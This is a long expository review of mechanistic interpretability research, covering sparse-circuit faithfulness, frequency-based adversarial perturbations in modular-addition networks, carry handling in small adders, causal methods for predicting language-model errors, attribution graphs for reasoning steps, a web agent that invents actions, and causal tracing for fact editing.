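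They did build a tool that could help. They trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" at each layer that translate activations between the two. They could then change a single channel in the sparse model and apply the translated change to the dense model. In a prompt with a double-quoted string, shifting the channel for the type of quotation mark sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing with a single quote. The effect was weaker on a task about whether a line of code should end in a colon.

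They did not try this on the bracket-counting task. These sparse models were also trained to match their dense partner, so agreement between the two cannot show that separately trained models arrive at the same algorithm.

### Cleaning up the circuit

The count of 7 nodes and 4 edges is for a circuit that Gao and colleagues simplified by hand. They spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because the circuits looked simple. The bracket diagram leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in the last MLP layer. The six channels in their description have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the omitted parts have another 1,217. They think it would be hard to trace this circuit without examples of the task to guide the search.

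They argue that the omitted parts are redundant. Layer 3 mostly amplifies the average that layer 2 has written to channel 1249, so they removed layer 3's contribution and scaled up layer 2's to compensate. To check this, they replaced layer 3's output to that channel with a linear function of layer 2's. The model's loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the output to zero, so the substitute avoided about four fifths of the increase. A similar substitution for the last MLP layer avoided nearly as much. They warn that rescaling can hide real complexity if researchers use it freely.

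*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on other tasks, found that pruning can produce small circuits that perform well without reflecting what the model does. One test used an invented rule that makes no sense in English: the next word should be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed the rule more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

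Uniform attention, which averages over tokens, can be a product of pruning, as another of the replication's examples shows. One head attended strongly to a person's name in the original model but equally to every token in the pruned circuit, because pruning had removed its queries and keys. The circuit still worked because its remaining channels were active almost only on names.

This may not be true of the bracket circuit, which the replication did not test. The replication also mostly used zero ablation, and its author suspects that mean ablation, which Gao and colleagues used, may give more faithful circuits. The better reply is that dilution occurred in the unpruned model. If the bracket head had attended selectively to open brackets in that model, adding numbers to the list should have mattered much less.

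The replication also shows how such a circuit could lead to wrong predictions. The author repeated the pruning from 100 random starting points on a simplified version of the indirect object task, using only prompts with one male and one female name. Many of the resulting circuits did well on those prompts but almost always failed when both names had the same gender. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender prompts, so these circuits would have predicted failures that did not happen.

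### Limits of scale

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense models, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models to match leading systems. They suggest studying small sparse models for patterns that may recur in larger dense ones, so it matters whether the bracket result carries over to dense models.

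Most of a sparse model also remains unexplained. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a follow-up paper at ICML 2026, used language models to write a short account of when each weight matters, then tested each account on new data. This worked for 17 to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5 to 9% in two dense ones.

### Starting from the failures: acronyms in GPT-2

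Researchers can also look for failures first and examine the circuit afterwards. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) did this in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied GPT-2 small, the model with the indirect object circuit, on the task of predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym, such as the "O" after "The Chief Executive Officer (CE".

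They first used activation patching to find the heads that mattered most, which were head 11 in layer 8, head 9 in layer 9 and head 10 in layer 10. Their experiments suggested that these heads attend to the third word and copy its initial.

They then searched for third words that would make the model fail. Because words are discrete and can't be adjusted gradually, the search adjusted the vector that represents the third word and kept the other words the same. At each step, it found the real noun nearest to the vector, computed which change to that noun's vector would most favour a wrong letter, and moved the vector accordingly. The search did not use the three heads. The researchers repeated it until they had 1,000 misleading inputs.

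By the researchers' measure, words beginning with A were 6 times more likely to appear among these inputs than in the original data, and words beginning with S were 3 times more likely. García-Carrasco and colleagues infer that the model is more prone to errors on these letters, but the search might reach some nouns more easily than others. Measuring the error rate for each initial across the whole list of nouns would show which explanation is right.

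The researchers returned to the circuit only after this. On the misleading inputs beginning with A, all three heads pushed the output away from the right answer, the layer 10 head most strongly. That head consistently favoured the letter Q, both on these inputs and on those beginning with S. It is a likely source of the error, but the account of the circuit describes copying an initial, which does not explain why A or S would become Q. No one could therefore have predicted these failures from that account. The researchers also selected inputs on which the model was wrong, so any head that strongly affects the answer was likely to look harmful. Ablating the head on these inputs would have given stronger evidence by showing whether the right letter came back.

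The search's advantage is that it can find failures nobody has thought of. García-Carrasco and colleagues note that inspecting a circuit for weaknesses by hand takes time and experience. A fair comparison would mean running their search on the bracket model, with as much effort as Gao and colleagues spent on the circuit, and checking whether it also found the distractor comment and the long lists.

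## Arithmetic in transformers: which sums fail and which perturbations work

Arithmetic is a good test case because anyone can work out the right answer to a sum. An account of how a network adds should imply which sums it will get wrong, much as the averaging account implied errors on long nested lists. The account gains more support if it correctly predicts which sums of the same length will fail and which won't than if it predicts only that harder sums fail more often.

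### Adding numbers on a circle

The most complete account is of modular addition, in which totals wrap round at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task and reconstructed its algorithm from the weights. The network represents each number as an angle on each of several circles, adds the angles, and gives the highest score to the answer whose angles match the totals.

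On a 12-hour clock, each number lies 30° after the one before. For 8 + 7, the angles are 240° and 210°. They add up to 450°, which is 90° after a full turn, and 90° is the angle for 3. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with a standard identity:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

For 240° and 210°, this gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, the cosine of 90°.

Each candidate answer then receives a score, the cosine of the gap between its angle and the total. On this circle, 3 matches the total exactly and scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87. A second circle separates the answers further. If each number lies 150° after the one before (frequency 5 instead of frequency 1), 3 still scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. When the scores from the two circles are added, 3 scores 2 and no other answer scores more than 1.

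The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. When they replaced parts of the network with the corresponding formulas, performance did not fall and sometimes improved. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found a similar algorithm in a recurrent network, which processes its input one step at a time, and linked the frequencies to accuracy by intervening on the weights.

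### Perturbations at the model's own frequencies

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to cause a mistake. A whole number cannot change slightly, so researchers perturb its numerical representation. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) attacked a network with an MLP and no attention that adds two numbers modulo 113 with perfect accuracy. Each number enters the network as a list of 113 values, with a 1 in the number's own place and 0 elsewhere. The attack adds small amounts to the values for one of the two numbers.

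The network's first step extracts sines and cosines at about seven frequencies. The algorithm therefore implies that a pattern of additions should work if the added amounts rise and fall as a wave at one of those frequencies, because that changes the extracted sines and cosines. A wave at any other frequency cancels out almost completely.

Stevinson and colleagues first used projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the error, within a size limit. This method uses the network's gradients but no knowledge of the network's algorithm. The dominant frequencies in its successful perturbations matched those the network had learned, and none of these perturbations fooled networks with other frequencies. The researchers then built a perturbation from waves at the learned frequencies and compared methods on the sum 0 + 0.

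| Perturbation | Smallest size that caused an error |
|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 0.17 |
| Waves at the learned frequencies | 0.22 |
| Change to a single value | 0.97 |
| Random noise | 2.04 |
| Equal amount added to every value | 6.20 |

The constructed perturbation had to be only about 1.3 times as large as the one found by gradient descent. The last row is a partial control, because changing everything by an equal amount adds a wave of frequency zero, which the algorithm does not use. Waves at nonzero frequencies that the algorithm does not use would be a closer control. The test also covered only one sum.

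*Attacking the Representation Manifold* (ICML 2026) uses the model's algorithm to predict that efficient attacks will target the model's frequencies. It separates a perturbation into a phase shift, which turns a number's angle, and an amplitude change, which alters how strongly a frequency counts. Three measurements supported the prediction. Successful gradient-based perturbations concentrated on the model's frequencies, attacks restricted to those frequencies were competitive with unrestricted ones, and the overlap between two models' frequencies predicted how well attacks transferred between them. The last result extends Stevinson and colleagues' finding from models with different frequencies to models that share some of them.

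An attack usually has to change several frequencies at once. In the clock example, turning the 8 by 30° on the first circle makes that circle point to 4. The second circle still favours 3, so 3 keeps the highest combined score, at 1.87 compared with 1.37 for the runner-up, 5. Stevinson and colleagues give the same explanation for why disrupting one frequency in their network is not enough.

The right frequencies would be hard to predict by chance, since most possible frequencies would have been wrong. But the prediction tests only how the network represents numbers. If the first step extracts just seven frequencies, small perturbations can act only through those seven, whatever the later layers do. Two networks could both fit the prediction by representing numbers on the same circles, yet combine the angles differently.

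*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) summarises earlier work that called the rotation algorithm the "clock" and described an alternative, the "pizza", which networks can also learn. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, an ICLR 2026 paper, argues that networks thought to use different algorithms use the same one. The attacks on frequencies cannot settle whether the algorithms differ.

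Changing the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each neuron, gives more information about how the network combines the angles. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) trained a network with ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, then replaced it at test time with |x|, x² or x⁴, and accuracy remained perfect. Squaring fits the account because (cos A + cos B)² contains 2 cos A cos B, a product that the identity requires. Plain x gives no such product, so the account implies that replacing ReLU with x should destroy the network's accuracy. The successful swaps guided the paper's theory rather than being predicted by it.

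A more exact forecast would name the wrong answer that a perturbation produces. If an attack turns the angles by known amounts, the algorithm implies which answer the network should give. That forecast may be wrong, because the algorithm describes what the network does with whole numbers, and training does not force the network to behave the same way between them, where perturbed inputs lie. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) examined Nanda and colleagues' circuit one frequency at a time and found that its map from inputs to outputs distorts shapes and reverses orientation in places.

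Adversarial training, which includes perturbed inputs in the training data, changes the network's weakness, but the evidence on how is mixed. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* predicts that it makes a model more robust by broadening the range of frequencies the model uses. In the clock example, each extra circle would add another contribution to the answer that an attacker has to overcome. The study links this benefit to greater use of the model's capacity.

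Stevinson and colleagues used certified training, which aims to guarantee the right answer for every perturbation below a set size. When attacks could change each value by at most 0.002, this training raised accuracy from 0% to 96%. Larger perturbations still succeeded through the same kind of frequency disruption as before. A network could use more frequencies and still be vulnerable only at those frequencies, so the two results are compatible. Training a network to use more frequencies without showing it any attacks would test whether the additional frequencies alone make it robust.

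### Carries in a one-layer transformer

A carry in addition can change digits far to the left. People deal with this by starting from the units, but a transformer that writes its answer from left to right must produce the most significant digit first. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers, with each digit as a separate token.

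The model calculates each answer digit separately, one step before writing it. Its three attention heads each supply one piece of information. For the hundreds digit, they are:

- the sum of the two hundreds digits, ignoring carries
- whether the tens digits sum to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less
- whether the units digits sum to 10 or more

An MLP layer combines the results. Quirke and Barez propose that it memorises the answer for each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, but they did not test this. On sums without carries, they found that ablating the head that adds the digits raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

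A column that sums to exactly 9 passes on any carry it receives. In 45 + 55, the units produce a carry, the tens sum to 9 and pass it on, and the hundreds digit becomes 1. The model uses the units when it calculates the hundreds, so it can get this sum right. In 445 + 555, both the tens and the hundreds sum to 9, so the thousands digit depends on the units, three columns away. The model does not use the units when it calculates the thousands, so it should wrongly write 0 there instead of 1.

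This is more precise than predicting that sums with many carries are hard. In 77777 + 66666, every column produces a carry, but none sums to 9, so two neighbouring columns are enough to determine each digit. The account implies that the model should get this sum right but fail on 00445 + 00555, which looks easier.

Quirke and Barez report low loss on sums like 45 + 55 and high loss on longer chains of carries. A second model, trained from a different random start with a different optimiser, had the same weakness. However, their evidence for the high loss on long chains is mainly noisy training curves. Their table of final losses groups short and long chains together, and that group has the lowest loss, below 0.001, compared with 0.021 for sums without carries. They caution that these figures are not very informative because the groups made up very different shares of the training data. They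 also say their analysis predicted the failure, but they present the finding while discussing the training curves, so it is hard to tell whether they made the prediction before seeing the failure.

A follow-up paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024, since revised), reports that the one-layer model answers 555 + 446 with 0901. The original algorithm gives 0001. A model would write 0901 if it computed each digit from only that column and the one to its right.

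| Sum | Right answer | Looking two columns to the right | Looking one column to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 045 + 046 | 0091 | 0091 | 0091 |
| 045 + 055 | 0100 | 0100 | 0000 |
| 555 + 446 | 1001 | 0001 | 0901 |

Overall accuracy suggests the opposite. With random digits, a column produces its own carry 45% of the time and sums to exactly 9 in 10% of cases. A model that looks two columns to the right should therefore get about 98.7% of five-digit sums right, while one that looks only one column to the right should get about 83%. Quirke and colleagues report 99% accuracy for the one-layer model, which fits the original algorithm, as does the low loss on 45 + 55. The conflicting example may come from a different training run. Chains should fail under both rules, so identifying which rule a given model follows would require checking its exact wrong answers on a larger set of sums.

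### More practice or another layer

Quirke and colleagues trained the model on more long chains, which are otherwise rare. It learned faster, but the loss did not fall. Giving the single layer four or five heads did not help either. The smallest design that substantially reduced the loss had two layers with three heads each. This supports the explanation that one layer cannot combine information from enough columns, and is evidence against the rarity of long chains being the whole cause of the model's failures on them.

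The larger models instead classify each column as producing a carry, not producing one, or uncertain, where uncertain means that the digits sum to 9. They then resolve each uncertain column using the columns to its right. In 555 + 448, the units produce a carry, which passes through the uncertain tens and hundreds and makes the thousands digit 1. Quirke and colleagues trained 46 models on addition, subtraction or both, with a larger share of difficult cases in the training data. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million sums.

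Experiments with matched controls support this newer account. In a five-digit model, keeping only 48 of 152 components preserved 94% of the accuracy when the rest were mean-ablated and 62% when they were resample-ablated. Random sets of 48 components preserved none. In four models studied closely, changing only the deciding carry altered exactly the answer digits that should change under the algorithm. Control swaps that left the carry unchanged did not have this effect.

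Other small models divide the work in a similar way. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) found that the first layer of a two-layer model mostly adds digits and the second handles carries. It also found suggestive evidence of this division in three language models with 7 billion parameters.

### Many partial rules in language models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) argue that large language models do arithmetic with many partial rules, or heuristics, instead of one algorithm. They studied models released between 2021 and 2024, including GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 70B. For each of the four basic operations, they identified important neurons and sorted them by the numbers that activate them and the answers they promote.

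An invented example shows how such rules can combine. For 47 + 38, one neuron might respond to pairs that add up to a number in the 80s and raise the logits of every answer from 80 to 89. Another might respond when the final digits are 7 and 8 and raise the logits of answers ending in 5. 85 is the only answer whose logit both neurons raise. If the second neuron stays inactive, 85 has no advantage over 83.

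*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises evidence that ablating the arithmetic neurons sharply reduces arithmetic performance but leaves many other abilities comparatively intact. The ablations show that arithmetic depends on those neurons, but they do not test the descriptions of what each neuron responds to.

The heuristics account attributes wrong answers to weak support for the correct one. This explains little on its own, because a model's wrong answer by definition has a higher logit than the correct one. The account becomes informative if researchers measure support only from neurons whose heuristics they have already described, and if low support predicts errors on new sums better than the size of the numbers or the count of carries does.

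It would also have to rule out the possibility that the correct answer receives its usual support while a rival receives unusually strong support. Rai and colleagues found this pattern in closing parentheses, when unreliable components dominated. Researchers could distinguish the two causes by comparing correct and incorrect sums of similar difficulty, provided they measured the support for both answers.

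Nikankin and colleagues list several neurons that affect the output but fit none of their heuristics, and suggest that these may also belong to the collection. If any unexplained neuron can count as another heuristic, their account rules out very little, which makes it harder to test. The modular addition account is stricter, because a successful attack at an unused frequency would contradict it.

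Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that language models look only one digit ahead to decide whether to carry. This one-column rule, listed in the table above, implies that a model cannot get both sums right in certain pairs. In 152 + 243 and 158 + 243, the hundreds digits are the same and the tens digits sum to 9. A model that uses only those columns must produce the same first digit for both, but the answers are 395 and 401. The sums are the same length and differ in a single digit, so general difficulty would not explain why the model always gets at least one wrong.

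Baeumel and colleagues report that the rule works fairly well for two numbers and fails for more. It fails because adding more numbers makes it more common for a column's digits to leave its outgoing carry undecided. With two numbers, this happens only when the column sums to 9, which is 10% of the time with random digits. With three numbers, the incoming carry can be 0, 1 or 2, so the outgoing carry is undecided whenever the column total ends in 8 or 9, which is 20% of the time. With four numbers, it is 30%.

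## Predicting whether a language model will be right on unfamiliar inputs

The rules for carrying digits imply which sums a model will get wrong. Most tasks have no rule that exact, and users often want to know only whether a particular answer is right. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a causal account of a model helps predict if its answers are right on inputs unlike those used to develop the account. Most of its experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters.

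Researchers have reasoned that a model that reliably solves a task probably has a systematic way of doing so. If they can find an intermediate result that the model relies on for familiar inputs, they can check whether the model also computes that result for an unfamiliar input. If it doesn't, its answer is more likely to be wrong.

### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

One task is a version of the indirect object task in which the prompt explicitly asks for the name that is not repeated. The simple causal model for this task has one internal variable, which records whether the answer is the first or second of the two names.

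They located this variable with distributed alignment search. This method learns a subspace, a set of directions in the residual stream, such that swapping the values along those directions changes the answer as the simple causal model predicts. It trains on pairs of inputs that the model answers correctly. Each swap combines two vectors:

new vector = part of the base run's vector outside the subspace + part of the source run's vector inside it

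For the name task, the best subspace had 256 dimensions, and the best layers were 9 to 12, at the second mention of the repeated name. This account is much coarser than the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small because it specifies one variable and its location but not the components that compute it.

Counterfactual simulation uses the unfamiliar input as the source of a swap. Suppose the unfamiliar sentence contains Chinese names and the right answer is the first one.

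1. Run the model on this sentence and save the value of the position variable.
2. Choose a familiar sentence that the model answered correctly. If it begins "Then, Alice and Bob" and Alice is the giver, the answer is "Bob", the second name.
3. Run the model on the familiar sentence, but insert the saved value. Since that value should mean "first", the simple causal model now predicts "Alice".
4. Check whether the network answers "Alice".
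5. Repeat this with other familiar sentences. The score is the share of runs that give the predicted answer.

A high score means the saved value determines the answer as expected, whatever sentence surrounds it. Another version of the score uses the probability of the predicted answer, which avoids extracting an answer from the model's text.

To know what the swap should do, the researchers need to know what the saved value is supposed to represent. Huang and colleagues say that they can infer this from either the unfamiliar sentence or the model's answer to it. Inferring it from the sentence amounts to working out the right answer, which gives the method information that the model's confidence lacks. If they infer it from the model's answer instead, a clear but mistaken value can pass the test. For example, if the saved value wrongly represents the second name, the model will answer with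 that name and the swaps will consistently produce it.

In another task, the language model must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The simple causal model has two variables, one for each bound, and the researchers test them separately. They noticed that the language model may answer "no" as soon as it finds that the price is below the lower bound. If so, replacing the upper-bound variable's value in such a run with its value from another run would not change the answer.

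Value probing takes less compute because it needs no extra runs of the model. A linear classifier is trained on familiar inputs to read the variable's value, such as "first" or "second", from the same subspace. The score for an unfamiliar input is the classifier's confidence in its reading. A probability of 0.95 suggests that the model has computed a clear value, while 0.55 suggests that it has not. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers for training.

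### Five tasks and ten changes

The other three tasks were naming the country of a city, answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and obeying an instruction not to identify passages from Harry Potter. For each of the five tasks, Huang and colleagues made two changes that left the task the same. For example, they wrote prices in pounds instead of dollars, or added a fifth exam option that read "The correct answer is A". They chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy, by 1 to 27 percentage points.

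The model got half the examples in each test set right and half wrong. The researchers evaluated each method by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

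They compared their methods with two kinds of baseline, confidence scores and correctness probes. Confidence scores use the probability that the model assigned to its own output. Correctness probes are linear classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors to tell right answers from wrong ones. One probe used the vector at the last token of the prompt, a common choice. Another used background variables, which are parts of the internal state that have no role in the simple causal model, and a third used the causal variable itself. The table shows one change for each task.

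| Change | Best confidence score | Probe: last token | Probe: background | Probe: causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in pounds | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.556 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.541 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Different example cities | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.837 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| Misleading exam option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
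| Reworded Harry Potter prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.660 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 changes and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. Its performance also varied less as the task became harder. The prompt for the city task includes two worked examples, and examples from Suriname lowered accuracy much more than examples from Vietnam. The best confidence score had an AUC-ROC of 0.933 with the Vietnam examples and 0.739 with the Suriname examples, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.932 and 0.931.

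Counterfactual simulation had the largest advantage over confidence where the researchers knew most about the task. On the exam questions, it led by 0.04 when the prompt had a misleading option, but on ordinary questions it scored 0.785 and confidence scored 0.810. Huang and colleagues suggest that it did less well here because law and algebra questions share only the multiple-choice format, so their causal model covers how the language model selects an option but not how it works out the answer. Confidence was clearly better on longer Harry Potter passages, scoring 0.931 to counterfactual simulation's 0.860.

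Nobody needs the method in practice for the tasks where it gets the best results, because a short program can find the unrepeated name or compare three prices. These tasks are more useful as tests of the causal account than as applications.

### Causal variables compared with background variables

The three correctness probes are trained the same way but read different parts of the model's internal state. Across the ten changes, the average score is 0.78 for the probe that reads the causal variable, 0.71 for the one that reads the last token and 0.68 for the one that reads background variables.

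This bears on whether the researchers have found a cause. Many parts of a network can predict correctness on familiar inputs. On the city task, the background probe reached 0.859 before any change. But the correlation can be incidental. If the model made more errors on long city names, any part of the state that recorded length would predict errors until a new prompt broke the pattern. A variable the model uses to produce its answer should stay informative as long as the model keeps using it. If the researchers had picked the wrong part of the state, they would have less reason to expect its predictions to hold up better than those from other parts.

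The causal variable predicted correctness better than the background variables on seven changes and worse on three. One of the three was a reworded name prompt, where it scored 0.665 against 0.749. On the exam and Harry Potter tasks, the causal variable is located at the last token, so two of the probes read almost the same information and score nearly the same. The comparison is also stronger evidence for the variable's location than for the algorithm, because a probe can succeed without anyone knowing what the variable means.

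### Why control over the answer does not guarantee good predictions

The variable with the highest interchange intervention accuracy may not be the best predictor of whether the model will be correct. Huang and colleagues found that, on familiar inputs, prediction improved as interchange intervention accuracy rose, but only until that accuracy approached 1. Some representations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly on changed inputs.

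They attribute this to the model computing these early representations easily, whether or not its final answer is right. Suppose it always checked the lower price bound correctly and made all its mistakes on the upper one. Swapping the lower-bound variable would have the predicted effect every time, but the variable would be equally accurate whether the answer was right or wrong, so it could not be used to tell the two apart. It would affect the answer without causing the errors. Testing swaps only on inputs the model answers correctly cannot reveal this, just as the high faithfulness of the GPT-2 name circuit did not show that the circuit missed most of the model's errors.

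Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two language models answer "Yes" or "No" to whether programs were correct, then tried to predict which answers were right. In some later layers of one model, gpt-oss-20b, swaps produced the intended answer 91 to 95% of the time. But value probes trained in those layers and tested on a different programming language reached only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than probes on random subspaces of the same size. Two earlier layers gave better predictions, even though swaps there succeeded only 54 to 64% of the time.

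Results on the other model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, partly confirm those of Huang and colleagues. When the programming language changed, value probes scored 0.70 to 0.75 on the learned subspace and 0.48 to 0.61 on random subspaces. Random subspaces are a well-matched control, so this gap shows that the choice of directions mattered. The learned subspace also beat the best non-causal method by about 0.04 on average. However, value probing did as well as counterfactual simulation, so the swaps themselves added nothing. On gpt-oss-20b, neither method significantly beat the best non-causal one. When the researchers trained on programming puzzles and tested on practical coding tasks, every trained method fell below chance for Qwen3-Coder.

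Campos and colleagues also held difficulty constant by comparing verdicts on different programs written for the same problem. All the trained methods then scored about 0.62 for Qwen3-Coder under a change of language. The methods had largely detected which problems the model judges unreliably, rather than which individual verdicts were wrong. Huang and colleagues' scores also combine questions of varying difficulty, so part of their signal on the exam questions may likewise reflect difficulty.

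### Detecting faulty reasoning steps from attribution graphs

Counterfactual simulation needs a simple causal model of the task, which researchers rarely have for open-ended reasoning. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) instead looked for general signs that a computation has gone wrong. They studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as it solved problems in written steps.

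For each step, the researchers built an attribution graph, a map of which internal features influenced an output and how strongly. They obtained the features by replacing every MLP layer with a transcoder, which is trained to reproduce the layer's output with only a few of its many units active. These units are often easier to interpret than ordinary neurons. The researchers traced influence backwards from the output and kept the parts of the graph that accounted for most of that influence. They then summarized the graph with statistics such as how many features were active, how strongly, in which layers and how densely they were connected. They trained a classifier on these statistics to distinguish correct from incorrect steps.

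The steps came from true-or-false expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The baselines included the model's confidence and probes on its internal vectors. The table gives AUC-ROC.

| Tested on | Best baseline | Trained on the same task | Trained on one other task | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 0.588 | 0.759 | 0.616 (arithmetic), 0.458 (word problems) | 0.652 |
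| Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.925 | 0.696 (true-or-false), 0.551 (word problems) | 0.905 |
| Word problems | 0.626 | 0.702 | 0.570 (arithmetic), 0.444 (true-or-false) | 0.706 |

The classifier beat every baseline on the task it was trained on, but in only one of six transfers to another task. Errors on different tasks evidently leave different traces. Training on all three tasks recovered much of the lost performance, so a single classifier can learn several kinds of error if it sees examples of each. Needing those examples limits its use on unfamiliar problems, where nobody has labelled the errors yet.

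A classifier with a good AUC-ROC can still raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of the errors, the classifier had to flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in word problems. Errors were rare, at only 0.2% of the true-or-false steps, so correct steps would greatly outnumber errors among the flagged steps. Zhao and colleagues say the method needs too much computation for practical checking and present it as a research tool.

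The classifier does not provide a circuit explanation, and it depends little on the graph's structure. Removing the statistics about connections lowered the arithmetic score from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing those about the activity and influence of individual features lowered it to 0.883.

Zhao and colleagues used the graphs to correct two errors. In one, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After finding that 5 + 9 = 14, it multiplied by 7 too early and got 98. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained an unusually active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to get 21, then reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected the other error by strengthening a feature that was not active enough.

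They take these corrections as evidence that the patterns the classifier detects help cause errors. The multiplication example shows that the feature affected the choice of operation. But a last-layer feature that promotes multiplication would probably do so in correct steps too, so suppressing it might break those. Applying the same rule to many steps and counting the errors it corrects and introduces would show whether the graph had identified a fault or only a feature that influences the next word.

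Researchers have also used attribution graphs to diagnose individual errors. In one mathematics problem from *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), the marker at the start of the text had most of the influence on the wrong answer, and the reasoning in the prompt had very little. The paper concludes that the model had a built-in preference for the wrong token and had not misread the reasoning. That diagnosis would be more convincing if the marker had much less influence when the model answered similar problems correctly.

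### A web agent that invents buttons

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried several of these tools on a language model carrying out tasks on live websites. At each step, they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a list of the actions available on the page and told it to choose one. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that was not among the options.

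A linear probe at the end of the prompt predicted these invented actions with an AUC-ROC of 0.80, before the model had written anything. The probe is useful because it works this early. Once the model has written an action, a program can compare it with the list. The researchers also trained a probe at the point where the model starts to specify the page element. Adding a vector along that probe's direction to the model's internal state turned 85% of invented actions into valid ones, but made 7% of valid actions invalid.

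They were much less successful at finding the components responsible. Their best intervention, which strengthened all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved the output of three MLP layers, corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Strengthening a single MLP layer tenfold could make the model fail, but it often produced garbled text instead of the plausible "Search" buttons it invented without intervention. They also tried a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal vectors into features much as a transcoder does, but the features that best separated invented from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words.

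Aghzal and colleagues also could not tell which property of the prompt's list of actions led the model to invent an action. The list mattered, because corrupting it sharply lowered the probability of "Search". In about half of the valid steps, the model had already used the same element and could recover it from its history even when the list was corrupted.

Activation patching works best with two prompts that differ in one known respect, but such pairs were hard to construct. The researchers tried removing the valid action that the model had chosen, expecting it to invent one, but it did so only 38% of the time. The original and altered runs then led to different pages, and the model chose the same next action in both runs in only 28% of cases, so there was no longer a comparable state to patch from.

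The effect of the steering vector also depended on how the prompt was written. When Aghzal and colleagues replaced the structured list of actions with a numbered one, the same vector corrected 58% of the invented actions instead of 85%, and the probes' predictions became much less accurate. They conclude that the tools can be used to detect and change the model's decision, but not to explain how the model makes it.

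## Editing facts: whether the place that stores a fact is the place to change it

Research on factual knowledge has examined in much more detail the gap between changing a model's behaviour and explaining it. A language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" must have stored that fact in its weights. The obvious way to make it answer "Rome" instead is to find the weights that store the fact and change them. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, and took their success as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

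### Causal tracing

Causal tracing looks for internal values that carry information about the subject of a fact, here the Eiffel Tower. It is a form of denoising. For the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", so the model loses track of the subject and "Paris" becomes less likely. In the restored run, the noise stays, but they copy in one value from the clean run, such as the output of layer 15 at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". They then measure how much this helps:

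effect of a value = probability of "Paris" in the restored run − probability of "Paris" in the corrupted run

If the noise cuts the probability from 0.90 to 0.05 and restoring one value raises it to 0.35, that value has an effect of 0.30.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring values in the last layers at the end of the prompt had a large effect, which is unsurprising because the model is about to answer there. Restoring values in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name also had a large effect, and a single value at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. MLP layers contributed most at this position, with effects of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

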